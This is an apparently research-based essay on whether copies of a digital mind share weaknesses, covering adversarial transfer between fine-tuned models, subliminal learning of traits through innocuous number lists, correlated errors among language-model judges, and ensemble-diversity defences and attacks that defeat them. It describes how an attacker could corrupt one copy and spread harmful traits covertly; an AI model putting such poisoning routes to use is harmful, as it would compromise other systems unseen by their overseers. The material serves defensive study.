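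With more training, copies near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, while those near the middle of either cluster became more firmly fixed in it. Longer training on the same task therefore neither brought all the copies back together nor kept spreading them apart.

This is the best evidence that copies can develop different weaknesses without anyone intending it. But for a defender, the number of clusters matters more than whether there are any. Suppose 20 copies split into clusters of 12 and 8, and each attack works on every copy in one cluster. An attacker who wants to compromise 17 copies needs two attacks. On the score used by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, that is 2 / 20, or 0.10, still close to the 0.05 of identical copies.

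The barriers don't contradict premise 3 either. Juneja and colleagues found that models that start from the same weights can differ, but they didn't compare them with language models trained from scratch. Their results therefore give no reason to think that models with the same starting weights differ more than separately trained ones.

### Weaknesses inherited from a parent

Siblings in the same basin are likely to share weaknesses, but confirming this requires testing attacks on them. The largest test is *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* by Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025). They tuned 21 publicly available image networks, known as backbones, into 352 classifiers for four collections of pictures, including pets and flowers. In about 20,000 comparisons, they developed an attack on one network and tried it on another from the same backbone.

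They also developed attacks using only the backbone, without any information about the target classifier. These attacks worked nearly as well as attacks made with full access to the target. On average, they were at least as effective as attacks developed on a sibling given the same further training as the target. Someone attacking a copied mind might therefore gain as much from stealing the original as from stealing one of the target's closest siblings.

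How the owner retrained a copy had the biggest effect on whether attacks made on its siblings also worked against it. These attacks transferred easily if the owner had trained only new final layers, but were substantially less effective if the owner had retrained all the weights. The next most important factor was whether the sibling and the copy had learned from the same pictures. Both findings suggest that training copies differently offers some protection, as long as the training changes the whole network.

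Arakelyan and colleagues also report that their backbone attacks far outperformed an attack with no inside knowledge. That comparison is weak, and less informative than the one with full access, because they let the uninformed attacker test only ten altered versions of each picture, while such attacks usually need at least a thousand.

In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) altered pictures to fool CLIP, a vision model trained on images and captions, then tested the pictures on more than 20 systems that other developers had built with CLIP. They changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The table gives scores out of 100 for one version of the attack, which they developed on a small CLIP encoder.

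| System | Task | Its own image encoder | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, smaller version | Outlining objects | Same type as the attacked one | 54.1 | 6.1 |
| SAN, larger version | Outlining objects | Larger | 57.7 | 14.4 |
| FC-CLIP, largest version | Outlining objects | Different design | 57.0 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA | Answering questions about pictures | Larger | 54.1 | 37.6 |

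Only the first row is a close analogue of a copied mind and its parent. The other systems contain encoders that don't match the attacked one, so a shared training method must account for much of the damage there. As a check, Hu and colleagues developed attacks on encoders of the same design that had been trained to classify pictures instead of matching them with captions. Those attacks transferred much less well, so a shared design was not enough for strong transfer.

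The damage also depended on the task. Systems that answer questions about pictures kept about two-thirds of their normal performance under the strongest attack, possibly because they can often guess an answer from the question's wording. Systems that detect objects kept only 29 per cent for the kinds of object they had trained on and 14 per cent for new kinds, where they rely more on what CLIP learned. A copy may thus inherit a weakness mainly in skills it has not practised since copying.

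The most quoted figure for text comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), which studied ten pairs of classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each pair consisted of a parent model and a child made by fine-tuning it. The researchers used six kinds of attack, which misspell words, replace them with synonyms or rephrase whole sentences. On average, the child misclassified 78.57 per cent of the altered texts that the parent had misclassified, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 71.3 per cent.

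The figure is hard to interpret because Qin and colleagues didn't try the same examples on unrelated models. Attacks on the individual models succeeded 52.7 per cent of the time on average, so a child might fail on many of its parent's weak examples even if it had inherited nothing. Some models were also tested on text very different from their training data. One pair classified Japanese text, for example, but the attacks used reviews from English-language collections.

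Fine-tuning often made the models easier to fool. In the eight pairs with BERT's design, attacks succeeded 16.84 percentage points more often on the child than on the parent. In the two pairs with Electra's design, the child was harder to fool. Retraining a copy can therefore add new weaknesses to the inherited ones, and an owner who measures only how much the copies differ could miss this.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

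Siblings may also be able to change one another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a trait from another by training on data that has nothing to do with the trait. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
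3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal and compare it with a second student that learned from an ordinary model's numbers.

The first student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues reported the same effect with computer code and written reasoning, and found that harmful tendencies can be passed on as well as preferences. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in two open models and extended it to preferences for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the model Qwen named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. A third model, Ministral, hardly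 changed. For three animals, Qwen named the animal less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured it.

An attacker could corrupt one copy of a mind, which could then spread the change to other copies through work that looks harmless to an inspector. This could happen only if the copies learn from each other's output, as they might well do in a clan that shares notes and training material.

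Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect the effect between siblings. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows:

1. The teacher and student start with the same weights. The trait changes the teacher's weights by a small list of amounts, *d*.
2. For some unrelated input, let *g* list how strongly each weight affects the output. The teacher's output has then changed by about *g* · *d*.
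3. The student trains to match the teacher's output for that input. This moves its weights by η(*g* · *d*)*g*, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
4. The inner product of the student's move with *d* is η(*g* · *d*)². A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about.

In the toy network, suppose the trait raises the first output weight from 2 to 2.2. The teacher now outputs 3.2 for (1, 0) instead of 3. The student trains only on (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 4.4 instead of 4. The student's activations for that input are (2, 0), so training changes only its first output weight, which rises to 2.2. The student now also outputs 3.2 for (1, 0), so it has acquired the whole trait.

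A student that starts from different weights might have neurons that compute *a* and 10*b*, with output weights of 3 and 0.1, so it also begins by computing 3*a* + *b*. When it learns to match the teacher's output of 4.4 for (1, 1), nearly all the change goes to the weight on the larger activation. Its output for (1, 0) rises only from 3 to 3.004, so it does not pick up the teacher's trait.

But traits can in principle pass between networks without a shared start. The rotated version of the toy network would also reach 3.2, because rotation preserves the angles and distances that determine how learning about one input affects another. If separately trained networks are close to rotations of one another, some traits should pass between them too.

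### The dispute over subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models from different starting weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed a mechanism that could explain this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that an instruction such as "you love cats" acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a closely matching vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers used for training, the trait almost disappeared from the student.

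They argue that adding the vector makes the model talk about cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in a way peculiar to that model. Only a model that started from the same weights can work back from the numbers to the vector. When they added Qwen's own vector to Qwen, it became better at predicting the numbers of a Qwen teacher with the same trait. Adding OLMo's own vector to OLMo, a different model, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

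*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), questioned whether the effect matters outside one method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" limits how many independent changes it can make. In one series of experiments, Qwen named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 per cent of the time without training. After training, it did so 1 per cent of the time at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

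The 50.4 per cent figure also depended on the test opening with the same standard instruction as the training examples. When the researchers removed that instruction, the figure fell to 12.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to carry traits reliably. Blank and colleagues had likewise seen the effect only with low-rank training, and thought it also required an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

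Later experiments contradict the strongest forms of both claims. Lawrence Feng replied on the forum LessWrong that the effect appears at every rank, given enough data and the right learning rate. Tang, Anand and Paulo produced it while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, with an optimiser that uses one step size throughout (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, October 2026). LoRA may make the effect easier to obtain, but it isn't the cause.

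Tang and colleagues also tested how much a common origin matters, using families of models that differ in their initial random weights, their training data or both. For Pythia, "different data" means the same texts in a different order, and for OLMo it means a different collection of texts. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. By chance alone, this figure would rarely exceed 6 per cent.

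| What teacher and student had in common | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97 | 86 |
| Initial random weights, but different data | 47 | 37 |
| Data, but different initial random weights | 16 | 48 |
| Neither | 19 | 37 |

Traits can therefore pass between models that share neither initial weights nor data order, but much less often and less strongly. In successful Pythia runs, the probability of the favoured animal typically rose by 0.8 percentage points between such models, compared with 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same trained model. Copied minds belong in the table's first row. Sharing only the initial random weights helped traits pass in Pythia but not in OLMo, which fits the finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that a common random start doesn't stop networks from diverging.

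When the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and not only on the words the teacher chose, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs no longer had a consistent advantage. Common origin matters a great deal if copies exchange only finished work, but it may hardly matter if they train directly on each other's probabilities.

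Another experiment bears on how long copies can keep influencing one another. Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia saved at different points in its original 143,000-step training run. Teachers made from the version at 85,000 steps passed their preference to later versions more strongly than to students made from their own version. So, at least in that model, continued training didn't stop an older copy from influencing later ones. However, the later versions had only had more of the same kind of training, not different experiences.

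An attacker would also have trouble controlling which trait spreads. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) had five open models each teach a student that started from the same weights, then measured how the student's preferences changed across 30 possible answers. In 75.3 per cent of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. For instance, a teacher that preferred vermilion mostly produced a student that preferred red. The competing answer was usually related to the teacher's, so an attacker might still get close to the intended result.

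*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a proposed defence that substantially reduced subliminal learning by penalising a student model for moving away from its original predictions, most heavily at the start of training. It also found that even training on data from a teacher with no special preference can shift a model's preferences. The penalty protects a copy from picking up stray traits by keeping it close to the original, but this makes copies harder to vary and probably preserves the weaknesses they share.

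### From a copy's first day to retraining from scratch

New copies all have the same weights. If they are also in the same state, with the same active memories and no randomness in their responses, any input that fools one will fool them all. Attacks on internal activations also work equally well on every new copy, because there is no rotation between the copies' internal representations to weaken the attack.

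After modest retraining, premise 3 still looks right. None of these experiments found that copies of the same network were less alike than networks that started from different weights, and the one that compared them directly found the copies closer in their weights, representations and mistakes. Retraining does give the copies some protection, which is weakest when only the final layers change and stronger when all the weights change and the copies learn different tasks. Attacks developed on the original network remain a particular danger, so a saved original needs at least as much protection as any working copy. That complicates Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that earlier saved states of a mind should review later changes to it, because someone has to keep those states where they can be run.

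How long the resemblance lasts is much less certain. Most of these networks had only brief further training on a narrow task. A copied mind might live and learn for longer than its original had before the copying, and experiments on fine-tuned classifiers are weak evidence of how much the copies would still have in common by then.

Retraining a copy from scratch makes it an independently trained network with the original's design. Small attacks developed on the other copies may well fail against it, but it could still relearn any weakness that comes from the data, as separately trained networks do. It would also lose everything the original knew, so the owner would save only the cost of designing a new mind. Retraining from scratch can't defend an emulated person, because replacing the weights with random ones would erase that person.

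## How much difference deliberate variation can produce

An owner who wants copies to fail separately, without erasing what they know, could deliberately vary their further training. Software engineers tried a similar remedy for faulty programs decades ago, called N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer wins. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never fail together. The same would be true of varied copies of a mind, but only if they also failed independently.

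### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

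Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy.

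Ron, Baudry and Monperrus got a similar result when they repeated the experiment with AI programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the same specification to five AI coding systems, which used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the initial tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 made at least two of these programs fail, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs, including some in each language, failed on the same 419 inputs.

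Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed, but any group in which two members had the common fault failed on all 419 inputs that triggered it.

### The coincident-failure formula

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate development doesn't guarantee separate failures. They define θ(*x*) as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on the input *x*. If two teams work separately, both of their versions fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

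P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the figure for independent failures. The second is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than they would by chance, even if the teams have had no contact.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and that no version ever fails on the rest.

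1. The mean of θ is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so a typical version fails on one input in 200.
2. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability 0.005² = 0.000025.
3. They actually both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times as often.
4. The variance of θ accounts for nearly all of this, since it is 0.0025 − 0.000025 = 0.002475.

Voting doesn't help in this example, because on a hard input each version is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority, however many versions vote. If θ were 0.7 on the hard inputs, voting would make failures on them more likely, because at least two of three versions would fail 78 per cent of the time.

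### When an attacker chooses the input

The formula assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can choose the input with the largest θ. A single attack then compromises a share of a large population equal to that θ, however rare the input is.

Identical copies of one mind that fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs have the same average failure rate as the varied population in the example. But with identical copies, θ is either 0 or 1 for every input, so the attacker's best input compromises all of them, compared with half of the varied population.

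A second attack might compromise minds that survived the first. If a mind's failures on different hard inputs are unrelated, each new attack compromises about half of the remaining minds, so three attacks would compromise about 17 of 20. On the score that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for pools of networks, that is 3 / 20, or 0.15, compared with 0.05 for identical copies. But if the same half of the population fails on every hard input, the other half is safe from all of these attacks.

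In the programming experiments, the worst input Knight and Leveson found made 8 of 27 versions fail (30 per cent), and Ron and colleagues' figures imply that theirs made 18 of 48 fail (37.5 per cent). Both experiments used random inputs, so a deliberate search might find inputs that make more versions fail. Neural networks are probably more vulnerable to such a search than ordinary programs, because an attacker can usually construct a hard input by altering an easy one.

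### Which changes in training change the errors

Adding noise to a trained network's weights changes its errors little. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, made variants of trained image networks in four ways, such as moving the weights in a random direction or switching off random neurons. Some variants had very different weights, but their predictions stayed close to the original's. When networks were trained from new random starts, their predictions differed from the original's much more often, at the same accuracy. The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks, so random noise looks like a poor way to vary copies of a capable mind.

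In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared many kinds of variation on one scale. They paired a ResNet-50 with other networks that differed from it in one or more respects, and counted the ImageNet photographs that only one network in each pair classified correctly. To keep the comparison fair, they used networks that classified between 74 and 78 per cent of the photographs correctly.

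| What differed from the original network | Photographs only one network got right (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 8.5 |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 8.5 to 11.3 |
| Design | 10.3 to 14.7 |
| Training objective | 12.5 to 12.8 |
| Training data | 12.5 to 23.0 |

If two networks with 76 per cent accuracy made independent errors, exactly one of them would be right on about 36 per cent of the photographs. The figure was much lower even for the most different pair. The accuracies imply that a network trained with a new seed repeated more than 80 per cent of the original's errors, while ALIGN, the most different network, repeated about 53 per cent.

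The ranking in the table is less clear than it looks because the categories overlap. A network with a new design often needs new training settings, and the networks with different data usually differed in other ways too. One of them had learned from a larger collection of labelled pictures and scored only 12.5, no more than many networks with a new design. The high scores came from CLIP and ALIGN, which had learned to match images from the web with text, so both their data and their objective were unusual. Only two networks differed in their objective alone.

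Because they were trained differently, CLIP was better at recognising man-made things and the ResNet-50 was better at recognising natural ones. This fits the comparison of 162 vision models, in which the training task affected how many features a model shared with others but the design had no clear effect. These results suggest that an owner of copied minds would get more variety by giving them a new kind of experience than by changing the seed or the learning rate.

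### Ordinary tests and unusual inputs

Networks that perform almost identically on ordinary tests can behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions.

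The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on many more pictures. They tested both groups on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the share of pictures on which two networks from the same group disagreed. The last two columns divide this share by the group's average error rate, because networks that make more mistakes can disagree more often.

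| Group | ImageNet (per cent) | ObjectNet (per cent) | ImageNet, relative to errors | ObjectNet, relative to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s trained from scratch | 16.0 | 50.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| BiT copies with one parent | 6.4 | 25.3 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The siblings disagreed less than the separately trained networks on both tests, even after accounting for the siblings' greater accuracy. Their common parent may not be the only reason, because BiT also had a different design and more training data. The last two columns show that most of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet comes from the networks making more errors there. Strange inputs seem to make these networks fail more often without making their failures much more independent.

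Language models that start from one parent can still differ widely on some kinds of unusual input. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the random seed. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary sentences. On trick questions in which the second sentence swapped the first one's subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) notes that the copies that used grammar and those that ignored it lie in separate loss basins found by Juneja and colleagues.

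An attacker who happened to use swapped sentences would therefore fool some copies and not others. But McCoy and colleagues also found that all 100 copies got the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary test items wrong. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the estimated value of θ for those items is 1. Some of the items were probably mislabeled in the test, but others required counting or basic knowledge about the world. An attacker would choose items like these over ones on which the copies differed, so large variation on one kind of input can leave the worst case unchanged.

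Small differences in test scores can also be misleading. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that it would be only 0.21 on an unlimited supply of test examples. For the larger version, most of the variation was real. The range McCoy and colleagues found is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test examples, but a gap of one or two points between copies might be.

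### Errors in large language models

Recent studies suggest that similar ability can lead large language models to make similar errors, even when they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one of them, Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which could account for part of the difference.

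Kim and colleagues estimated how much each shared characteristic raised that agreement. On the other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer added 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, since two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than two average models. A close relationship between two models can have a larger effect than all of these factors. One of Meta's models for images and text, built on a related language-only model, chose the same wrong answer as another Llama language model 97 per cent of the time.

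Accurate models agree more often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to remove that effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a score called error consistency:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90 per cent accuracy and independent errors would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, the score is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Goel and colleagues refine this by treating different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gives to each option. On their measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

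Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared models closer to current ones. They asked each model to judge which of two answers was better, and correlated the models' errors. A correlation of 0 would mean unrelated errors, and 1 would mean identical errors.

| Judges | Average correlation between errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
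| Three Gemini models | 0.42 |
| Two copies of a small Qwen model, fine-tuned with different seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Five small open models from different developers | 0.20 |
| A leading commercial model and a small open one | 0.07 |

The correlations in the first three rows are all high, even though the models in the first row come from separate companies. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). The three models in the first row are equivalent to only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each question hardly changed the overlap among the leading models. The cause of the overlap is unknown. When the researchers fine-tuned three small models with reinforcement learning, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, so that kind of training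 alone probably doesn't explain it.

The correlation in the last row is low partly because the judges differ so much in accuracy. Two judges can't make all the same errors if one makes far more of them, and with these accuracies the correlation couldn't have exceeded about 0.5. But 0.07 is still far below that limit. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the GPT, Claude and Grok models were slightly more accurate by themselves. An owner could get similar variety by keeping some copies less capable, but those copies might also be easier to fool.

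*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. Even two perfect forecasters would have closely correlated errors, because an unlikely event would surprise both. These correlations therefore reflect both shared flaws and uncertainty that no forecaster could remove.

Random seeds seem to matter less than what the models have in common, at least in larger models. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared models' predictions of the next word with the words that followed the same text in their training data. In the two larger model sizes, training runs with different seeds and data orders differed less from each other than from the data, so they had departed from the data in partly the same way.

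These results change the ranking of sources of variety for large models. Models with a common parent still seem to make the most similar errors, and changing the random seed still adds little variety. But using models from different developers adds less variety than one might expect when the models are similarly capable. Copies of one capable mind would have both a common parent and similar abilities.

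### Training against shared weaknesses

All the variation so far was a by-product of choices that engineers made for other reasons. A more direct approach is to penalise networks during training for having the same weaknesses. In 2020 Huanrui Yang and colleagues introduced a method called DVERGE, which works on a small group of image networks. For two of them, it works as follows:

1. Take two training pictures with different labels, such as a ship and a dog.
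2. Alter the ship slightly until one of the first network's layers responds to it almost as it does to the dog. To a person it still looks like a ship.
3. Train the second network to label the altered picture "ship".
4. Swap the networks' roles, and repeat with new pictures.

The altered picture contains the fragile patterns that the first network associates with dogs, so the second network learns not to rely on them. Neither network has to resist attacks made on itself, so each can keep fragile patterns that the other doesn't use. The method therefore reduces accuracy less than ordinary training against attacks does. Attacks made on one network fooled the other much less often than they do between ordinary networks, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only slightly. An attacker with direct access to one network could still fool it easily.

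A second method, from Zhuolin Yang and colleagues in 2021, penalises weaknesses that point in the same direction. Its name is transferability reduced smooth training, or TRS. For each picture, it calculates a network's gradient, the list of numbers that describes how fast the error rises as each pixel changes. An attacker usually alters the picture in roughly that direction. For two networks with gradients *g*_A and *g*_B, the penalty is

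penalty = *a* × |cos(*g*_A, *g*_B)| + *b* × largest nearby value of (‖*g*_A‖ + ‖*g*_B‖)

The settings *a* and *b* determine how much each part counts. The first part is zero when the gradients are at right angles, which means a small step that harms one network has no immediate effect on the other. The second part keeps the error from rising steeply anywhere near the picture. This is needed because gradients at right angles at one point can turn towards each other a short distance away. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues proved that right angles alone don't guarantee low transfer. In their tests, TRS resisted attacks better than six earlier methods for training groups of networks.

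Right angles also don't prevent a combined attack. Suppose one toy network computes 3*a* + *b*, another computes *a* − 3*b*, and an attacker wants to lower both outputs. The direction that lowers the first output fastest has no effect on the second. But if the attacker lowers *a* by two units for every unit they raise *b*, each output falls at 71 per cent of its fastest possible rate. Making the change 41 per cent larger lowers each output as much as the original-sized change would if aimed at that output alone.

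With *N* such networks at right angles, the change has to be √*N* times as large as for one network, or about 4.5 times for 20 networks. That could be real protection if the attacker has a strict limit on the total change. But if the limit applies to each pixel separately, and the networks depend on different pixels, the attacker can make every change at full strength in one picture.

These defences have done poorly in stronger tests. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each, and one of those defences relied on making a group of networks diverse. In 2022 Yunrui Yu, Xitong Gao and Cheng-Zhong Xu introduced MORA, an attack that adjusts how much weight it gives to each network in a group as it searches. Older attacks added the networks' gradients together, so gradients that pointed in different directions could cancel out and make the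 group look safer than it was. Most of the group defences they tested had almost no resistance to MORA on CIFAR-10 pictures, even when the attack could change each colour value by only about 5 steps out of 255.

This result is somewhat less discouraging for a population of minds than for a group that gives one joint answer. MORA can sometimes defeat a group by changing its combined answer while most members are still right, but an attacker who wants to compromise most of a population has to fool most of its members. The pairwise transfer rate is more relevant to that goal, though an attacker with access to several copies could search for one input that fools them all.

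### From small image networks to general minds

The main experiments with DVERGE and TRS used groups of a few small image classifiers. A population of a million minds has about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare during training, so the owner would more likely train a few variants and copy each one many times. With eight equally common variants and no transfer between them, each attack would compromise 12.5 per cent of the population, and seven attacks would compromise 87.5 per cent. That is much better than losing everyone to one attack, but adding more copies of each variant wouldn't make the attacker's task harder.

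Both methods also require researchers to specify in advance what an attack looks like. For pictures, they can limit the change to each pixel and search for the worst case in a few seconds. An attack on a general mind might be a forged document or a long conversation, and no simple limit covers every such attack. Copies trained to have different weaknesses to one kind of attack could still share weaknesses to another, much as the 100 copies of BERT differed on swapped sentences but failed together on other examples.

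Copies would also have a less favourable starting point than the networks in DVERGE's groups, which didn't descend from one trained parent. They would begin with every weakness in common, and networks fine-tuned from the same parent often stay in one loss basin. The penalty would have to remove common weaknesses as well as prevent new ones, without damaging the abilities and memories that made the original worth copying. This is untested in a large general model. The broad ranking seems more likely to carry over than any of the figures, because evidence from image and language models suggests that new seeds matter little.

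Repairs can also reduce variety. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might remove faults unique to one program more easily than faults the programs share. Hardening every copy against the same known attacks might have a similar effect, since networks trained to resist attacks tend to ignore the same changes to a picture.

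## Evidence from human brains and shared illusions

Human minds share a broad design but have different histories. If different experiences were enough to make minds fail independently, people should share few weaknesses. Human brains are also directly relevant because some digital minds might be emulations of them.

### Matching one brain to another

Neuroscientists often compare people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity from blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They can line up two brains by anatomy, but even within the same region, the fine pattern of activity for something like a dog's face differs between people. Researchers face a similar problem when they match neurons between two networks trained from different random seeds.

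Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, introduced a solution called hyperalignment. They scanned 21 people who were watching the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, and studied a region on the underside of the brain that helps to recognise faces and objects. The method has five steps, which they carried out separately for each half of the brain:

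1. For each person, record the activity of 500 voxels at 2,205 moments in the film. Each moment becomes a point in a space with 500 dimensions.
2. Take two people, and find the rotation that brings one person's points as close as possible to the other's, pairing points from the same moment.
3. Average the two sets of points, rotate a third person's points to fit the average, and continue until everyone is included.
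4. Rotate each person's original points to fit the group average, and calculate a new average.
5. Find each person's final rotation to the new average. The same rotation can then carry that person's responses to other pictures into the common space.

A rotation keeps all distances the same, so it can't make two people's responses match if their brains arrange the film's moments in different patterns. To test the match, Haxby and colleagues trained a classifier on other people's responses and used it to identify what a new person was seeing. For the film, they fitted the rotations on one half and tested them on the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

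| What the person saw | Chance | Others' data, matched by anatomy | Others' data, after hyperalignment | Person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 18-second part of the film | Under 1 | 32.0 | 70.6 | – |
| One of seven kinds of face or object | 14.3 | 44.6 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| One of six animal species | 16.7 | 37.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |

After hyperalignment, a classifier trained on other people's data worked as well as one trained on the person's own. The group classifier had more data to learn from, so this doesn't show that the brains were identical. The rotations also had to be fitted to varied material, since those fitted to still pictures worked for the same kinds of picture but poorly for the film.

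Results outside the visual system have been less consistent. For finger movements, *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* (2021) reports 88.8 per cent accuracy with other people's data after hyperalignment, compared with 46.0 per cent after matching by anatomy and 94.7 per cent with the person's own data. For imagined actions, *Hyperalignment of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation* (2020) reports a peak accuracy of only 47.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

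*Hyperalignment*, a review by Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), reports how much of the arrangement people share. For one small brain area at a time, the researchers measured how similar each person's responses were to each pair of film moments, then correlated these similarities between people. The average correlation was 0.21 when brains were matched by anatomy and 0.32 after hyperalignment. Noise in the scans lowers both figures, but large individual differences are still possible.

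Hyperalignment usually requires everyone to see the same film. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, dropped that requirement by using a version of the method that translates between text encoders without matching examples. Eight people had each looked at thousands of photographs, and the researchers fitted the rotations without using any photograph that more than one of them had seen. They then took one person's response to a new photograph, rotated it, and looked for the closest response in another person among 515 photographs. The closest response was to the same photograph 82 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance.

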